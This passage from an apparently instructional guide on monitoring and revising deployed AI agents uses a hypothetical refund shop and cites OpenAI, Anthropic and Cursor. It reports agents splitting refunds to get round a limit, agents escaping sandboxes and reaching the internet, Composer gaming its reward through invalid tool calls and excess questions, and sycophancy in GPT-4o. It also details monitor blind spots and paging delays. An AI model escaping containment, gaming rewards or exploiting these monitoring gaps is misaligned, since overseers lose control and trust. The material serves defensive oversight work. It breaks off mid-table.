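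OpenAI notes that blocking safeguards also limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. The shop should therefore log each blocked action and what the agent did next. If the refund tool rejects a $260 refund and the agent then tries two payments of $130, the shop learns more from those attempts than from the rejection alone.

### Nine bad runs among 1,009 alerts

Suppose a company ten times as busy as the shop has 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 1,009 alerts a day, of which only 9 are for bad runs, or fewer than one in 100.

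This is the base-rate problem. If b is the share of runs that are bad, d the share of bad runs the monitor catches and f the share of harmless runs it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

With b = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, about 0.9% of alerts are real. Catching every bad run would find only one more a day and raise that share to only about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise it to about 8%.

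The company can have a reviewer model read the alerts before any person does. Suppose this model keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Share that are bad | Staff time at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% | 8,333 hours |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Kept by the reviewer model | 8 | 50 | 14% | 5 hours |

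One person can read 58 alerts in a day, while 1,009 would need a team of more than ten. With only 58 alerts, though, reviewers never see about two of the ten bad runs. That may be acceptable when the failure is a badly worded apology, but the risk of a stolen payment justifies a lower threshold and more staff.

As the agent improves, a larger share of the alerts are false. If only two runs a day are bad, the same system sends staff about 52 alerts, of which one or two are real. Staff who dismiss 50 false alarms a day may start to dismiss real ones too. The company can test for this by adding a few recorded violations to the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

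Measuring the share of bad runs that the monitor catches is harder. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a person would have to read about 10,000 random runs to find one. Developers therefore also test monitors on past incidents and invented violations, but these may be easier to recognise than the agent's future violations.

### When reviewers share blind spots

The drop from 1,009 alerts to 58 depends on the reviewer model classifying runs differently from the monitor. If both are built on the same model and receive the same text, they will often flag the same harmless runs.

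| Share of false alarms the reviewer model keeps | Alerts that reach staff | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | 14% |
| 25% | 258 | 3% |
| 50% | 508 | 1.6% |

Shared blind spots also limit how many of the monitor's missed bad runs a second model can catch. A reviewer model that sees only alerts cannot catch any of them. Suppose instead that both models read every run and either can raise an alert. There are ten bad runs a day, and each model misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bad run only 1% of the time, or about once every ten days. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the company still misses one bad run a day.

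An average catch rate can hide this problem. Two models might each catch 90% of the violations in a test, yet both accept an agent's false claim that a customer had approved a payment. If a new fault made the agent invent approvals in ten runs in one day, both models could miss all ten.

Using a model from another developer may help, but checking different evidence is a better safeguard. A coded rule that looks for an approval number in the shop's own database cannot be misled by a persuasive sentence. A human reviewer also needs the original trace, because someone who reads only the model's summary may repeat the model's mistake, just as the employee who approved $240 relied on the agent's proposal.

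### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers and a human response. The early layers use little computing power, leaving more for cases that look suspicious. The details below come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

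| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flags as many potential problems as possible and accepts more false alarms |
| 1: Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of tests |
| 2: Investigating agent | The agent's available history, including earlier parts of a long run | Reconstructs events and can run code in isolation to check evidence |
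| 3: Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | Compares the transcript with outside evidence and decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, because it is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the company with 100,000 runs, the monitor misses one bad run each day, and a 5% sample would include one of these about every 20 days. A reviewer model that caught 90% of the bad runs in its sample would find one about every 22 days. If it tended to miss the same kinds of runs as the monitor and caught only 20%, it would find one about every 100 days.

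Some runs skip layers. Reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models, and all internal use of Codex, bypass the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. Layer 3 is for sensitive work such as training, evaluations and internal coding. For other work, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly. A separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth researching even if it poses no immediate danger.

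The design reduces shared blind spots because the probes, transcripts and network logs are different kinds of evidence. An agent that leaves an attack out of its reasoning may still make a network connection that appears in the logs. But the reviewer and investigator both rely on language models, and the investigator normally starts from what the reviewer flagged.

OpenAI has also started checking agents' actions sooner. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), its monitor for internal coding agents read interactions after sessions ended in March 2026. By October, the reviewer model checked advanced training runs and Codex at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work. OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that works for ten hours without returning control could otherwise do a lot of damage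 before its first review.

Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of this advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. OpenAI gave no detection rates, so outsiders cannot do the base-rate calculation for its system.

False alarms still limit OpenAI's use of paging. Where paging is on, the most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for alerts from training the most advanced models. Other alerts trigger pages only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

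A version of the system covers customers' use of tools with models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation, show the user what it found and automatically alert a business customer's own security team, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. A shop that used such a model would need someone to receive those alerts and the authority to act on them.

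### How quickly the alerts came

OpenAI tested the expanded system on recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in. It alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes its staff would have had time to intervene before the agents reached outside services.

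OpenAI reported this result itself, and it built the safeguards after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. The safeguards may miss an attack that takes a different route. The replay also provides little evidence about false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alert every few minutes would have passed too.

An early alert helps only if someone reads it in time. Under the paging rules that Diario TI describes, an alert from an evaluation at six on a Friday evening might wait until nine on Monday morning. That 63-hour delay would be more than twice the 30-hour warning in the replay. An automatic pause would take effect without waiting for someone to read the alert.

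A live incident in September 2026 provides better evidence of response times. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused this kind of training and strengthened its containment. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

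The monitoring took place after the action, so it did not stop the model from reaching the internet, but it gave staff a chance to limit what followed. This case involved the only kind of work with round-the-clock paging, so 18 minutes is a poor guide to other workloads. It also comes from OpenAI's own account, which cannot include breaches that its monitors missed. Monitoring coverage has had gaps, so the absence of an alert does not prove that nothing went wrong.

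### Releasing to a few users first

A deployer can limit the damage from slow or missed alerts by releasing a new agent to a small share of users. The table shows the effect for the shop, which has 10,000 conversations a day.

| Share of customers | Conversations a day | Failures a day if the agent fails 1% of the time | Time to reach 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 2 | 15 days |
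| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 3 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | 100 | About 7 hours |

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean conversations would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the fault rate, if the monitor misses nothing. The small release takes longer to reach 3,000 conversations, but it exposes far fewer customers to any fault in the meantime. It is a poor way to find very rare faults, because at 200 conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about once every 50 days.

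The shop should choose at random which customers get the new agent and keep the old agent running for everyone else. If complaints rise only in the new agent's group, the new agent is the likely cause, but if they rise in both groups, a late courier may be responsible. Volunteers would be easier to recruit, but they may be more patient than other customers or ask for different things.

A staged release can also move from a developer's own staff to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research in isolated environments, then for internal use, then for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates why the internal stage is useful. When internal use of its long-running model led to incidents, the company paused access. It built new tests, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control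 before restoring limited access.

OpenAI says it could catch these problems because the release was limited and monitored, but it cautions that findings from internal use may not carry over to other settings. Similarly, a shop that tested its agent on its own staff would be testing it on unusually easy customers, because staff know the refund rules.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in an agent's behaviour, or in the requests it receives, after release. A deployer can look for it by comparing current rates with an earlier baseline.

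Some variation in the daily count is normal. If the monitor flags 1% of the shop's conversations, it will average 100 flags a day, usually between 80 and 120. An alarm set at 120 would go off by chance about ten days a year. Raising the threshold to 130 would reduce that to less than once a year, but the alarm would respond more slowly to a real change.

The total number of alerts can hide a serious change. In the company with 100,000 daily runs, if bad runs rose from 10 to 20 a day, the monitor's daily alerts would rise only from about 1,009 to 1,018, and chance alone often moves that total by 30. The violations staff confirm would rise from about 57 a week to 113, which is hard to miss. The company should therefore track confirmed violations as well as alerts.

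The alert rate may also rise because the mix of requests has changed. Suppose the monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and 5% of gift returns. If gift returns grow from 10% to 30% of conversations in January, the overall rate rises from 0.95% to 1.85%, even though the agent handles each kind of request as before. Comparing rates within each kind of request separates changes in the mix from changes in the agent.

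The shop can also replay the same few hundred stored conversations every week. If the results get worse, something in the deployment or the grader has changed, perhaps because the developer updated the model. If they stay the same while live failures rise, the cause is more likely new requests or a live tool that the replay does not reproduce. To check the grader, the shop can have it score a fixed set of old trajectories that people have already labelled. Any change in those scores must come from the grader, because the trajectories are the same.

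OpenAI applies a similar idea during training. It tracks how misalignment flags change between steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Rates are harder to compare after release because users, tasks and settings all change, and a rare failure may take months to show up in them.

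## Revising instructions, tools and tests after failures

After a confirmed violation, the shop can revise the agent's instructions, tools and memory, as well as the tests, but it rents the model and cannot alter the weights. A change to the live agent can reach every customer within minutes, whether it repairs the fault or adds a new one.

### From failed traces to test cases

Error analysis means reading failed traces and grouping them by cause. It works best if the reader notes what went wrong in each trace before forming the groups, because a list of causes drawn up in advance has no category for faults nobody expected.

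| What went wrong | Traces | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refused a valid gift return. | 21 | The instructions never mention gifts. | Instructions |
| It refunded a whole order when the customer returned one item. | 14 | The instructions do not define a partial return. | Instructions and refund tool |
| It split a large refund into smaller ones. | 9 | The refund tool checks each payment separately. | Refund tool |
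| It used an out-of-date delivery date. | 8 | The order tool stores old courier data. | Order tool |
| It acted correctly, but the grader marked it wrong. | 8 | The grader has an old price list. | Grader |

Adding another instruction would not help with the last two groups. The order of repairs also shouldn't depend only on frequency, since nine split refunds may cost more than 21 refused returns that staff can correct the next day.

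Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple test cases drawn from real failures, and to write them so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If a capable agent fails every one of many attempts at a case, the case is usually flawed. Sometimes a failed case exposes a gap in the policy. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench because it found a loophole that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. A deployer has to decide whether to close such a loophole or accept the agent's answer.

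New cases should first go into a set that the agent is expected to find hard. Once a repair lets the agent pass them reliably, they move to the regression tests, where Anthropic expects a pass rate close to 100%. The shop then makes one change, reruns the old and new cases, and releases the revised agent to a few customers before the rest.

### A limit in the tool or another line of instructions

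The nine split refunds went through without staff approval, but the shop's policy does not specify whether the $200 limit applies to each payment or to the whole order. The shop has to settle this before it can write a test. It decides that the limit applies to the whole order and writes five test cases.

| Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The customer returns one item that cost $260. | The agent hands over to staff and pays nothing. |
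| The customer asks for the $260 in two payments of $130. | The agent hands over to staff and pays nothing. |
| The agent refunded $120 on this order last week, and the customer now asks for $100 more. | The agent hands over to staff and pays nothing more. |
| The customer returns two items from one order, costing $60 and $80. | The agent refunds both. |
| The customer returns one item that cost exactly $200. | The agent refunds it. |

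The last two cases are there because an agent that sent every refund to staff would pass the first three. Anthropic recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, since testing only one leads to an agent that does it too often or too rarely.

The easiest repair is to add "Never split a refund to stay below $200" to the instructions. In a hypothetical trial of 100 runs, this might cut the number of split refunds from 31 to 4. Alternatively, the refund tool could add up all earlier refunds on the order and reject any unapproved payment that would take the total above $200. This would bring the number to zero, and an engineer at the shop could confirm it by reading the code instead of inferring it from a sample of runs.

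Enforcing a rule with a limit in the tool is the better repair when a program can check the rule using data it already has, violations are costly, and staff can handle exceptions. The $200 rule meets all three conditions. The rule that the agent should explain refusals kindly doesn't meet the first condition, so it has to stay in the instructions.

If the tool returns only "error" when an order has reached its refund limit, the agent may retry or tell the customer that no refund is possible. The message should state that the order has reached its limit and that staff must approve the rest. The tool must also process refunds on the same order one at a time. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests before recording either refund and approve both, even if together they exceed the limit.

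### Telling an improvement from luck

Suppose the shop rewrites its instructions on gift returns and runs 100 test cases before and after. The new version passes 12 cases that the old one failed and fails 7 that the old one passed, so the score rises by 5 percentage points.

The exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 19 cases whose result changed. If the rewrite made no difference, each of these was as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, is

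p = 2 × [C(19, 12) + C(19, 13) + … + C(19, 19)] / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.36

A rewrite that was no better than the original would therefore produce a result this uneven about a third of the time. With 12 fixes, p would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the shop had 3 breaks or fewer. The rewrite may still be a real improvement. If the same proportions held across 400 cases, with 48 fixes and 28 breaks, p would be about 0.03.

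The shop should also read the seven broken cases, whatever the value of p. If one of them is a duplicate payment, a better score on gift returns does not make up for it.

Some of the 19 changes may come from the agent's ordinary variation between runs. If 20 of the 100 cases pass half the time, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ on about ten of them. The shop can measure this variation by running the old version twice. It can reduce the effect by running every case several times with each version and comparing each case's pass rates. Repeated runs of the same case still do not count as independent results.

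Even a large gain in scores can reflect a flaw in the test rather than a better model. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, recounts how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a newer model on data analysis and found that it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. He then read the transcripts and found a cause that no statistical test on the scores would have revealed: the newer model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which let it avoid a defect in the test software that affected the older model.

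### Automated revision with GEPA

A language model can also read failed traces and propose new instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely followed method of this kind. The name stands for "Genetic-Pareto", because the method breeds variants of the instructions and chooses among them with an idea from economics. It works as follows:

1. Divide the available cases into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting instructions on the selection set.
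2. Choose a variant from the pool and run it on a small batch of feedback cases.
3. Give a model the current instructions, the traces, the scores and any comments from the grader, and have it write a revised version.
4. Run the revised version on the same small batch, and discard it unless the score improves.
5. Score a surviving version on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the variant with the best average on the selection set.

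If the system has several components with their own instructions, each round revises the instructions for one component. GEPA differs from simpler searches in how it makes the choice in step 2. It keeps every variant that is best on at least one case, unless another variant does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. In the invented scores below, a grader has scored each of three of the shop's cases out of ten.

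| Variant | Partial return | Gift return | Payment timeout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 |

GEPA drops C because A beats it on every case, but keeps B, which has the same average as C and is the only variant that handles gifts well. It then picks A for further development two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the number of cases each leads. A search that always developed the best variant would work only on A and might never rediscover B's way of handling gifts. In a comparison on four tasks, always choosing the best variant raised the average score by 6 points, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.

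Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. They tested both on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's average score was 54.9, against 48.9 for GRPO and 45.2 for the untouched system. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task. GEPA used about 3,900 on average, mostly to score variants rather than to learn from failures. On one task, GEPA found its best instructions after 678 runs, while GRPO used 35 times as many.

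Most of the 6-point lead comes from two document-search tasks, where GEPA was ahead by 19 and 14 points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GEPA scored 32 and GRPO scored 38. A plausible explanation is that written advice helps most when the model is missing a procedure, such as what to search for next, and less when it lacks the skill to carry one out. The shop's failures on gift returns come from a missing procedure.

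### Methods that revise the whole harness

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from instructions to the rest of the harness, the program that decides what the model sees. They gave a coding agent a folder with the code, scores and full traces of every earlier version and had it write new ones. On three text classification tasks, the new harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE, an earlier system for managing a model's context. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on a legal task but fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry task.

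Lee and colleagues also varied what the coding agent could read. The median harness reached 34.6% when the agent saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had written summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the raw traces. This is a good reason for a deployer to keep complete traces of failed runs rather than only summaries.

Other methods differ in which parts of an agent they may edit. *AT-AT* (2026) changes only the agent's tools, while *AutoSaddler* (2026) changes instructions, tools and the code that connects them. *AutoSaddler* reports gains of 9.0, 9.6 and 10.0 points over the original harness on three benchmarks.

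Such gains can come from extra attempts rather than a better harness. A method that runs each task many times during its search has many chances to succeed, so a fair comparison gives the original harness the same number of attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, using three models and the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which revises the harness as a whole.

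| Method | Average success, no test results available | Average success, test results available |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Harness revised over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The first column gives results when the model chose the best of its five attempts, and the second when the choice was based on test results. Automatic revision did worse than plain repetition in both columns, and without test results it did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. The revised harnesses also brought limited benefit on tasks the search had not used. The researchers had switched off the part of the method that looks for ideas outside the benchmark, so the full method might do better.

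The comparison is less damaging for the shop than it looks, because the 82.0% is out of reach in production, where customers' requests don't come with a test that identifies the correct refund. The shop would gain more from a harness that works the first time, but it has no reason to expect a search guided only by the model's evaluation of its own work to produce one.

The same researchers found benefits on long games, which have unfamiliar rules and give frequent feedback. Revising the harness separately for each game did 80% better than repeated refinement with a fixed harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and 11% better on a second set.

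### Overfitting to the test set

Choosing the version of an agent with the best test score also selects for luck. Suppose an engineer writes 20 versions of the instructions, each with an 80% chance of passing any given case. On 100 cases, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%, but the 7-point gain will vanish on new cases.

The basic remedy is to hold some cases back. The shop can use one part of its cases to write revisions, a second to choose among them, and a third only once, just before release. Cases from the same complaint should all go in the same part, or the third part will contain near-copies of cases the engineer has already studied. Every decision based on the held-out cases makes them less independent, so the shop should also replace them regularly with cases from recent conversations.

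According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), earlier studies found that gains from automatic revision shrank markedly or disappeared on new tasks. The paper's method draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for all of them.

Held-out cases cannot reveal a shortcut that works on the whole test set. If the shop's test orders always list the returned item first, a revised agent could learn to refund the first item and would still pass the held-out cases. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar regularity in OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In 95.2% of cases, the line after a statement of units, such as "millions of dollars", began a table. A harness could exploit this layout without getting better at reading documents.

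Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the tasks the same but change how they are presented. One model revises the harness while another looks for harmless formatting changes that erase the gain. Later revisions must keep their gain under those changes. On 21 held-out programming tasks, a harness from an earlier method gained 8.57 percentage points but kept only 3.81 of them when the task descriptions and tool outputs were formatted differently. A harness revised with their method kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points.

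The loss of 4.76 points equals a single task out of 21, so this result is at most weak evidence. The difference was larger on an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts, though the researchers had built it themselves. After they removed the shortcuts, their harness scored 38.30% and the earlier method's scored 18.27%. In any case, the shop can easily shuffle the order of items, reword the customers' messages and rename fields in the tool results, then check that its latest repair still works.

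### Conflicting instructions and repairs that break something else

After each failure, engineers are tempted to add another line to the agent's instructions. After a year, a shop's instructions may tell its agent both to settle every complaint in a single conversation and to hand some refunds to staff. Which of these conflicting instructions the agent follows may depend on how the customer words the complaint.

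Even irrelevant text in a model's instructions can lower its performance. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for additions that lowered a model's score without contradicting the task. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. In most answers, the model copied the placeholder from the format instructions instead of giving its result. Ordinary irrelevant text will rarely do this much harm, because the search was designed to find the most damaging text.

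Combining two good sets of instructions can also lower performance. GEPA has an optional step that merges components from different variants. With Qwen3 8B, this step lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 38.6 to 28.2, below the unmodified system's 36.9. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the score on the same test.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fix that went wrong in production. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so in April 2026 the company added a line to its coding agent's instructions limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests before the release had found no harm. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days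 after its release.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a change breaks eight cases out of 100 and fixes five, the paired test gives p = 0.58, so the result is not statistically significant. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions. If a change might reduce the quality of the agent's work, Anthropic also adds a waiting period and releases the change gradually.

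Another of its changes was meant to delete an agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so the agent kept working with little memory of why it had acted as it did. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The shop's equivalent would be a customer who resumes a conversation the next morning, which a set of short simulated chats would never include.

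These two changes and a third, which had reduced the default amount of reasoning, reached different users at different times. Together they looked like a general decline, which made the causes harder to find. The shop can avoid some of this trouble by noting beside each line of instructions which test cases it is meant to fix. When the refund tool starts to enforce the $200 limit, an engineer can delete the line about split refunds, rerun its test cases and leave the line out if they still pass.

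*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents that revise themselves lose earlier abilities as they adapt to new tasks, whether they change their workflows, stored skills, memory or weights. Developers who measure only progress on the new tasks would not notice the loss.

### When an agent's own notes drift

Some agents write notes after each task and read them before later ones, so their behaviour changes without an engineer revising it. Suppose the refund agent, after the $240 payment for the coffee machine, writes "On partial returns, refund the whole order." It follows the note next time, and an employee approves the payment again. The agent takes the approval as confirmation and writes a second note saying the same thing. Deleting the first note would leave the second in place. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "procedural drift" for the way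 a poor method gradually becomes a habit.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle "error reproduction". They tested four kinds of memory with three open models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all in simulation. After ten rounds of practice, the agents tried tasks they had not seen before.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
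|---|---|
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries that it wrote from past runs | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records of past runs, from which it writes advice for each task and then discards it | 59.9% |

The researchers also compared discarding this temporary advice with storing it for later tasks. Storing it cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%. The success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at these tasks, fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Discarding the advice worked better in all four settings they tried. It does not break the cycle completely, because the record of a run made under bad advice remains in memory.

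Repeated rewriting can distort facts as well as rules. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked memories as models repeatedly extracted and rewrote them. With Gemma, the share of memories that misstated when something happened rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round, and the share that confused plans, possibilities and facts rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. In one example, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. In the shop, "wants to return the grinder" could become "returned the grinder", and the agent might then refund a grinder that the customer still has.

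One remedy is to keep the original entries unchanged and write every summary from them rather than from earlier summaries. *Reglos* (2026) stores each user's memory in a record that the agent can add to but not change. Better storage cannot prevent the largest share of the memory-related errors traced in that work, however, because in those cases the model already had the right evidence and made a poor decision. *GenericAgent* (2026) keeps only information that a successful tool call has verified. That rule would exclude guesses but still admit the note about partial returns, because the $240 payment went through without an error.

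The shop can version the agent's notes as part of the harness and run its regression tests with the current notes loaded. When an engineer finds a bad note, the stored inputs show which runs included it. The engineer can then review the refunds made in those runs and delete any later notes the agent based on them.

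## Training an agent on feedback from its use

A developer can also change an agent by retraining its model, and users' reactions can supply the training data. The shop rents its model, so it cannot do this itself, but the developer can if the contract lets it use the shop's conversations.

Suppose an employee changes a proposed refund from $240 to $210. The developer can add the corrected proposal to a set of examples and train the model to imitate it, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. It can also turn the reaction into a number, the reward, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The cycle then has five steps:

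1. Serve the current version to users, and store each response with what the user did next.
2. Convert each reaction into a reward.
3. Adjust the weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely.
4. Test the new version against the old one.
5. Release the new version and start again.

A common method for step 3 moves the weights in the direction given by the average of

R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

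where s is the situation, a is the model's response, π(a | s) is the probability of that response and R is its reward. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction that makes the response more likely, so a positive reward pushes the model towards a response and a negative one pushes it away. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, point out that the formula holds only for responses from the version being trained. Each update makes the stored responses out of date, so a developer that trains this way has to release new versions often.

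### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the customer liked the reply at the time | A refund that the policy forbids also pleases the customer. |
| Acceptance | Whether someone let the proposal through | An employee can approve $240 without checking the prices. |
| Edits and retained work | How much of the agent's work survives | An error that nobody notices survives too. |
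| Follow-up messages | Whether the customer complained | Some dissatisfied customers leave without a word. |
| Task outcome | Whether the final state passes a check | The agent may have skipped a required step, or the check may be wrong. |

Suppose 30% of customers give a thumbs up when the agent correctly refuses a late refund, and 90% do when it pays. If each thumbs up earns a reward of 1, paying earns an average of 0.6 more than refusing. The developer can have a grader subtract a penalty for each violation it finds. A penalty above 0.6 is enough if the grader catches every violation, but it must exceed 1.2 if the grader catches only half. Even a large penalty fails if the model can learn which violations the grader misses, because paying still earns more in those cases.

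Changing the training signal can replace one fault with another. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first trained Copilot, its programming assistant, to maximise the acceptance rate of its suggestions. GitHub realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count the accepted characters that stayed in the code. Its new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overlong suggestions padded with comments, so engineers had to penalise unnecessary commentary.

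### Cursor's training on user responses

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two models that it trains on live use. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

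0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The developer sets that threshold by choosing the two rewards.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now see 790 and accept about 253. Rejected suggestions would fall from 750 to about 537, so the improvement would come mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

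The other model, Composer, is a coding agent. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, but in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

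Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These figures come from the company, which gives no starting rates or margins of error. They suggest a small improvement in how users received the agent's work. They don't show whether the code was more secure or easier to maintain, since a user may keep a flawed edit for months before noticing the problem.

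Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make an invalid tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with such calls. Under the formula above, training made ordinary failed attempts less likely but did nothing to discourage invalid calls, so their share could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

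The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking is often right, but the reward gave the model no incentive to return to editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward. An agent in the shop could similarly learn to pass every difficult refund to staff if only its own mistakes counted against it.

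Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users have work to finish and object when the agent doesn't help. This is plausible for failures that users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but less plausible for failures that users like or cannot detect. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

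Frequent releases also make gradual decline harder to catch. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If each one lowered a test score by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison would look alarming, but the score would fall by 3.4 points in a week. A developer should compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval also contributed to a well-documented failure of a model update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

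The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

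An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The candid answer scores higher when w is below one-third. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, although neither signal has changed.

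OpenAI's review before release had several parts:

| Check | Result for this update |
|---|---|
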